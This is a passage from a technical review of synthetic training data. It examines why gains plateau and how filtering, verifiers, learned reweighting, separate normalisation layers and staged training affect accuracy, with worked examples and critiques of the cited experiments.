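Varied prompts don't altogether remove the limit on how much synthetic data helps. Yu and colleagues used 600 scene descriptions per ImageNet class, and accuracy still levelled off at about six synthetic images per real one.

Using several generators is another way to diversify the training data, since each may miss different things. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models on answers from either one language model or four, then measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted text written by people. The smaller Llama model predicted this text better than before fine-tuning when trained on answers from four generators, but worse when trained on answers from one. The larger model improved with several generators and changed little with one.

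This supports using several generators, but the single generator was always a Llama model, so the comparison is also between text from a model's own family and text from other families. Schaffelder and Gatt did not vary the volume of data or measure task accuracy, so their result cannot show whether several generators would delay a plateau.

As the text collections grew, the number of different words also rose much more slowly in synthetic text than in human text, whichever model wrote the synthetic text. Combining models may fill some gaps, but it won't add what all of them leave out.

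### Variety that the task does not need

Gains can level off even while a generator keeps producing new kinds of example, because the new kinds may be irrelevant to the test. Jung and colleagues showed this with two sets of 100,000 maths problems. One was generated from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, so it had many patterns of reasoning but a narrow range of topics and phrasing. The other was generated from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, so it had many settings for much the same mathematics.

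They trained models on part of each set and compared them with a model trained on a pool of about 1.5 million problems. With 50,000 problems, models trained on the reasoning-rich set reached 63% of that model's accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, while those trained on the persona-rich set reached 42%. The two sets scored about the same on a standard measure of diversity based on the meaning of the text, so that measure would not have revealed this difference.

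The set rich in reasoning also drew on 100 times as many example problems, so the result fits Guo and colleagues' finding that new questions help more than new ways of treating old ones. Personas had a similar effect in their experiment. In physics, adding personas made the wording of the answers more varied but lowered the best accuracy by 0.84 points.

How much diversity helps also depends on the test. Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models on datasets of similar quality but different size and diversity. On unfamiliar benchmarks, accuracy rose with diversity, and a diverse set of 10,000 problems often beat a less diverse set of 100,000. On new problems from the same sources as the training data, very low diversity lowered accuracy, but above a moderate level more diversity did not reliably help. The number of examples mattered more on these problems. Because the study compares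 the same models on both kinds of test, it is some of the best evidence that diversity stops helping sooner in-domain than cross-domain.

The gains from even useful variety can level off. Maini and colleagues raised the share of conversational text in a training set of fixed size from about 4% to 20%, and average accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.0%. Raising the share to 50% added only 0.1 points. The text was real, so the limits of a generator cannot explain the levelling-off.

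A researcher can identify which of these causes explains a plateau by measuring variety and accuracy together as the volume of data grows. If new kinds of example stop appearing when accuracy levels off, the generator has probably run out of them. If they keep appearing while accuracy stays flat, the test may not require them, or the limit may be bias or model size. The measure of variety has to reflect what the task depends on, or it will give the wrong result, as it did for the personas.

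Changing the source is a stronger test than measuring variety, because it shows directly whether new material raises accuracy. It could help explain why accuracy plateaus past 150% synthetic data in the SignFi gesture experiment. Researchers could train CsiGAN on recordings of more people, generate the same number of recordings as before, and see whether the plateau occurs at a higher accuracy.

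## Experiments that filter, reweight or stage synthetic data

Experiments that filter or reweight synthetic data also test why adding it unfiltered can lower accuracy. If wrong or unrealistic examples cause the loss, removing them should end it. If the cause is over-reliance on synthetic data, giving that data less weight should end the loss even with every bad example still in the training set.

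The two tests overlap, because a filter that discards a third of the synthetic examples also lowers the synthetic data's share of the loss. A fair test of a filter needs a comparison run that drops the same number of examples at random, or one that restores the filtered set to its original size.

### What a filter keeps and what it loses

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 examples and 20% of them are mislabeled. A filter drops 80% of the mislabeled examples and 20% of the correctly labeled ones.

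| | Generated | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Wrong label | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 | 680 |

The filter cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 5.9%, but half of the examples it drops are correctly labeled. How much this matters depends on which ones they are. Suppose 160 of the 800 correctly labeled examples are unusual, such as a papillon dog seen from behind.

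| How the filter treats unusual examples | Ordinary ones kept | Unusual ones kept | Wrong ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them as often as ordinary ones | 512 | 128 | 40 |
| Drops three quarters of them | 600 | 40 | 40 |
| Drops all of them | 640 | 0 | 40 |

All three filters keep 680 examples, of which 5.9% are wrong, so neither figure shows the loss of variety. Real filters probably resemble the lower rows, because a classifier trained on real data tends to be least confident about examples unlike that data.

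In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, Wang, Schmedding and Huber used two generators to make synthetic copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and kept only images that a classifier labelled with a confidence above 0.8. Classifiers trained on real photographs labelled 94% and 99% of the images in the two copies correctly, but classifiers trained on the copies labelled only 86% and 79% of real photographs correctly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the generators leave out rare cases, such as a car in the sea, though their filter may also have removed some of these cases.

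Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, measured a distortion of this kind in human data. They used existing methods to pick the most useful training pairs from about 155,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each labelled with the answer a person preferred. People preferred the shorter answer in 40% of all the pairs, but in 81% of the top tenth chosen by a method called TracIn. One sentence in the paper describes this skew in reverse. A model trained on that tenth had a test loss of 1.74, compared with 0.64 when TracIn kept 90% of the pairs. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the smaller set also had far fewer distinct pairs, so the skew may not be the main cause of the higher loss.

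### How good a verifier must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a filter, or verifier, has to be. Their answer uses three rates:

- *p*, the share of synthetic examples with a wrong label;
- *φ*, the chance that the verifier keeps a right example;
- *ψ*, the chance that it keeps a wrong one.

After filtering, right examples make up (1 − *p*)*φ* of the original set and wrong ones *pψ*. The right ones are in the majority as long as *p* is below the breakdown point:

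*p*\* = 1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

Feng and colleagues study a simple problem with two classes, a linear classifier and unlimited synthetic data. They prove that the classifier trained on the filtered data matches the best possible one below this point, but learns the exact opposite of the true labels above it.

In the example above, *φ* is 0.8 and *ψ* is 0.2, so *p*\* is 0.8. If 800 of the 1,000 examples were wrong, the filter would keep 160 right and 160 wrong examples. Without a filter *p*\* is 0.5, and with a perfect verifier it is 1.

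The breakdown point *p*\* depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A verifier that keeps just 10% of the right examples and 1% of the wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.91, better than the filter in the example. Discarding nine tenths of the right examples does no harm when data is unlimited, but a real project has a limited supply. *p*\* also does not measure variety, so the three filters in the second table would all have the same breakdown point.

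The theorem implies that enough unfiltered synthetic data should produce a perfect classifier even when 20% of the labels are wrong, because *p* is still well below 0.5. This makes sense only if the errors are scattered at random. A generator's errors tend to cluster, so most labels for one class, such as papillon dogs, can be wrong even if wrong labels are rare overall.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating synthetic data as noisy labels leaves out how a real generator's labels depend on its inputs. The breakdown point is therefore useful for comparing verifiers, but a poor guide to whether a particular generator needs one.

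### Testing verifiers on eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the theory in simulations and on two practical tasks. In the simulations, a perfect verifier made synthetic data as good as clean data. A weaker verifier, whose dividing line between the classes was tilted 15 degrees from the correct line, worked best with about 10,000 selected examples, and results got worse with more. Even filtered data can therefore lower accuracy as its volume grows if the verifier is weak.

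The first practical task was to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. A transformer trained on 200,000 correct examples got 20.2% of answers right to within 1%. It was then used as a generator, producing 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time, so its ratings did not reliably identify correct answers.

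Feng and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. Without a verifier, even 10 million answers produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The compared runs used the same number of examples, all of them synthetic, so neither the amount of data nor the synthetic share can explain the difference. This is strong evidence that bad examples cause harm.

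Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model outperformed the generator once *p*\* reached about 0.65, which means the verifier let through about 54% of the wrong answers. They describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts. But the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%, and at *p*\* = 0.65 roughly two thirds of the answers kept were still wrong. The model probably improved anyway because many wrong answers were close to correct, since two thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the correct values.

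The other task was summarising news articles. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then used it to summarise all of them. They compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

- **Overlap with the human summary.** Training on the best eighth gave a better model than training on all the human summaries.
- **The generator's own confidence.** This also gave a better model than the generator.
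- **The confidence of a fine-tuned Llama-3.** This worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator.

The overlap method is less useful than its results suggest, because it requires a human summary of every article. The test also scored summaries by word overlap, which favours a model trained on summaries selected by overlap. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain from selecting summaries by the generator's own confidence to the additional articles, which the generator had not trained on.

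The Llama-3 result is more useful to developers, since a stronger model is an obvious choice of verifier. The measured values of *p*\* correctly predicted that Llama-3 would do badly here. Measuring *p*\* requires some examples with known answers, but it takes much less compute than training a model to find out.

### When the verifier is biased

Yi and colleagues extended the theory to verifiers with a consistent bias. They studied linear regression, where a model estimates the numbers that relate inputs to outputs. The verifier has its own estimate of those numbers and accepts a synthetic example only if the example's label is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

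Filtering reduces random error by removing labels that are far off, and it pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. If the verifier is unbiased and the synthetic data unlimited, one round of filtering and retraining multiplies the squared error by about *v*², where *v* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for a stricter verifier. If *v* is 0.7, the squared error roughly halves. If the verifier is biased, the model takes on part of that bias, and more synthetic data will not remove it.

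Repeating the process moves the model closer to the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true value is 0, the model starts at 1 and the verifier's estimate is −0.2. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 0.4, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.125, and approaches −0.2. Its error falls from 1 to 0.05 in three rounds, then rises toward 0.2.

Yi and colleagues tested filtering with a small image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new digits, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of images of each digit, and the generator retrained on those. The researchers measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. With the verifier, the best FID was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits, but without it, quality collapsed.

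The verifier in the best run was trained on 60,000 real digits, so its selections gave the generator information it lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits brought smaller gains, and the weakest could make the generator worse. A developer with only 500 real examples could not train the best verifier from them.

Yi and colleagues selected the top 10% of samples for each digit separately because easy digits would otherwise have crowded out hard ones. Even so, they think the verifier rejected too many harder forms within each digit, and that this partly explains why quality levelled off. Filtering can therefore cause gains to level off, as well as prevent harm.

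### Filters that did not help

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, filtered for variety instead of correctness. They asked a language model for ideas in batches of five, without showing it the earlier batches. For exam questions, 34% of the output in the last 50 of 200 batches nearly duplicated something from the first 50.

The method discards ideas that the model rates as obvious, rejects any idea too similar to an earlier one, and rewrites the prompt to steer the model towards neglected topics. This eliminated the near-duplicates, but a classifier trained to sort the exam questions into categories did very badly with the strict version. The table gives its F1 score.

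| Exam questions | Categories used | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All | 688 | 33.2% |
| Strict filter | All | 197 | 1.2% |
| Unfiltered | Largest few | 355 | 83.8% |
| Strict filter | Largest few | 54 | 12.7% |
| Relaxed filter | Five | 164 | 44.9% |

Lingo and Chhajer conclude that the strict filter left too little training data and that relaxing the similarity limit from 0.85 to 0.90 solved the problem. But the relaxed run had 164 training examples, fewer than the 197 in the strict run with all categories. It also had only five categories, which makes the task easier. A fairer comparison is with the strict run on the largest categories, where relaxing the filter tripled the number of examples and raised F1 from 12.7% to 44.9%. That is still far below the 83.8% from unfiltered data.

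The filter itself accepted 919 of the 1,000 exam questions. Most of the loss came later, when the researchers dropped every category with fewer than ten examples. This removed many of the varied questions because they were scattered over many small categories.

Each classifier was tested on held-out questions from its own synthetic set, so near-duplicates in the unfiltered set could appear in both the training and test data and inflate that classifier's score. The experiment is good evidence that pursuing variety can leave too few examples per class, but it can't show which set would work best on real exam questions.

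Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a null result in *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*. They trained a network to locate people's joints in photographs. One filter checked that a synthetic image matched the task, and another checked that a pose-detection model could find a person with at least 12 clear joints. They scored the network by mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Training data | Images | Score on real photographs |
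|---|---|---|
| Real only | 1,589 | 0.746 |
| Real plus unfiltered synthetic | 2,068 | 0.761 |
| Real plus filtered synthetic | 2,107 | 0.753 |
| Unfiltered synthetic only | 479 | 0.449 |
| Filtered synthetic only | 518 | 0.430 |

Filtered data did slightly worse than unfiltered data both with and without real photographs, but Shen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so differences of one or two points could be chance. The filtered images also came from a separate generation run and weren't selected from the unfiltered ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't claim that filtering is useless.

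The filter also had little to repair. The synthetic-to-real ratio was only about 0.3, and the unfiltered images had not lowered the score. A pose-detection model labeled each image after it was generated, so an image that showed a different pose from the one requested did not automatically get a wrong label. The same model served as the second filter, so that filter could not catch errors the model made with high confidence.

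A filter that selects for difficulty can also be too strict. In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each question about an image 16 times, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions chosen by how often it succeeded. Fine-tuning on questions the model got right at most 8 times gave 49.1% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for randomly chosen questions. Lowering the limit to 3 times gave 47.2%, no better than random.

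In the same study, replacing more of the training set with synthetic examples lowered accuracy. GPT-4o rewrote the reasoning in these examples but kept the original final answers, so new wrong answers probably did not cause the drop. Shin and colleagues suspect a mismatch in content or style, which checking the final answers would not detect.

### Giving synthetic data less weight

The simplest remedy that keeps every example is to fix the probability that training draws a synthetic one. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (2023) sets this probability to 0.5 for each image in a training batch and reports that this setting worked in every domain tested. With 1,000 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones, training then uses each real image five times as often as each synthetic one.

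Giving the real and synthetic sets equal total weight reduces over-reliance on synthetic data, but it doesn't remove the generator's bias. In the worked model with 100 real measurements, 500 synthetic ones and a bias of 0.2, this weighting cuts the error from 0.029 to 0.013. Real data alone gives 0.010, so a fixed synthetic share of one half can still be too high.

*Gen2Det* (2023) uses a similar method for object detection, but makes each batch either entirely real or entirely synthetic. Combining the two datasets lowered performance, while alternating batches at a set rate made the synthetic images useful. The synthetic images had apparently already been filtered. If so, filtering alone was not enough, and the balance between real and synthetic data also mattered.

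Yu and colleagues also held the synthetic share fixed, among several other changes, in the ImageNet experiment where accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

A single weight treats a perfect synthetic example and a useless one alike. Driss and colleagues instead learn a weight for every example, using a small set of trusted data as a guide:

1. Start with equal weights and train the model for a while.
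2. Measure its loss on the trusted examples.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each training example had counted slightly more or less.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would have lowered the loss, reduce the others, and repeat.

They tested this on reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. The training data combined 45,000 pairs labelled by people with 110,000 labelled by the language model Gemini 3 Flash, a synthetic-to-real ratio of about 2.4. Gemini's labels agreed with people's 68% of the time. (People also disagree with one another, so not every mismatch is an error.)

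When human and synthetic labels were weighted equally, the mixture did no better than the human labels alone, and the synthetic labels alone did poorly. The mixture did better than either source once the weights were learned. Only the labels were synthetic, since both sets had the same kind of questions and answers. The result shows that flawed labels can prevent synthetic data from helping, and that weighting those labels is an alternative to discarding them.

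Learned weights can both reduce the total influence of synthetic data and favour its better examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of relying too much on synthetic data from the effect of bad labels. A comparison run that gave all the synthetic labels the same lower weight would separate the two. The weighted runs also had the benefit of 3,000 trusted human comparisons. In a related test on science and coding questions, however, using some trusted examples to set the weights and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them.

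The method takes a lot of compute. With 77,000 human-labelled pairs and a model of half a billion parameters, it needed about 58 GPU-hours to begin outperforming data selection methods that use less compute. Driss and colleagues reduced the compute needed by learning a formula that calculates an example's weight from its text. A formula learned on the small model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on examples it had not seen. The weights can overfit, though. In some runs, the loss on the trusted examples kept falling while the loss on new ones rose.

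### Separate normalisation layers

Some of the harm may come from how a network processes real and synthetic images together. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts each internal feature's batch average and divides the result by the feature's batch standard deviation.

Suppose a feature averages 0 for real images and 2 for synthetic ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. In a batch that is half synthetic, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. After rescaling, the real images are no longer centred on 0, and the differences between them are about 30% smaller than in a real-only batch. The network can learn to compensate, but doing so uses some of its capacity.

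Yu and colleagues avoided this by using separate normalisation layers, which rescale each kind of image separately. The layers improved several network designs, but only by about half a point. This remedy addresses unrealistic appearance, such as colours or textures that differ consistently from those in photographs. It can't correct wrong labels or supply missing variety, and it doesn't apply to most language models, which normalise each example separately.

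### Synthetic data first, real data last

Another remedy is to train on synthetic data first and then on real data alone, so that the generator's errors no longer contribute to the loss in the final stage. This should help if the harm comes from relying too heavily on synthetic data in that stage.

Wang and colleagues compared staging with simple mixing. The staged classifiers trained on synthetic images for 150 passes through the data and on real images for 50, while the mixed classifiers trained on both for 200. The table shows accuracy on birds, flowers and two sets of industrial product images, and includes their own method, gradient correction.

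| Training | Birds | Flowers | Products A | Products B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 43.2% | 52.1% | 66.4% | 90.0% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 39.6% | 37.7% | 81.1% | 91.4% |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 52.9% | 60.5% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Mixed, with gradient correction | 59.4% | 64.6% | 90.7% | 96.2% |

Staging did worse than mixing in eight of the study's nine comparisons, and on birds and flowers it did worse than real data alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the final stage having no synthetic images. But the staged classifiers also made only a quarter as many passes through the real images, which could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would give every method the same number of passes through the real data.

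Gradient correction uses both real and synthetic images throughout training. At each step, it calculates one change to the model that would reduce the loss on real images and another that would reduce the loss on synthetic images. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the second that opposes the first. For example, if the change for real images is (1, 0) and the change for synthetic images is (−0.5, 1), the correction removes the −0.5 and leaves (0, 1).

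The method improved on simple mixing in all nine comparisons, which suggests that conflicts between real and synthetic examples cause harm. However, it also sets separate strengths for the two changes, and Wang and colleagues tuned these strengths for each dataset, so better balance may explain part of the gain.

Staging can also fail because the final stage doesn't erase what the model learned earlier, as Riveros and colleagues suspected in their smartwatch experiment. Driss and colleagues prove that this can happen in a linear model with many more parameters than trusted examples. In their setting, the flawed labels teach the model to rely on an irrelevant feature, and the final training on a few correct examples can't fully remove that reliance, however much flawed data came before. Choosing the right subset of the flawed data removes the error in the limit, if enough of its labels are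 correct and the search over subsets is perfect.
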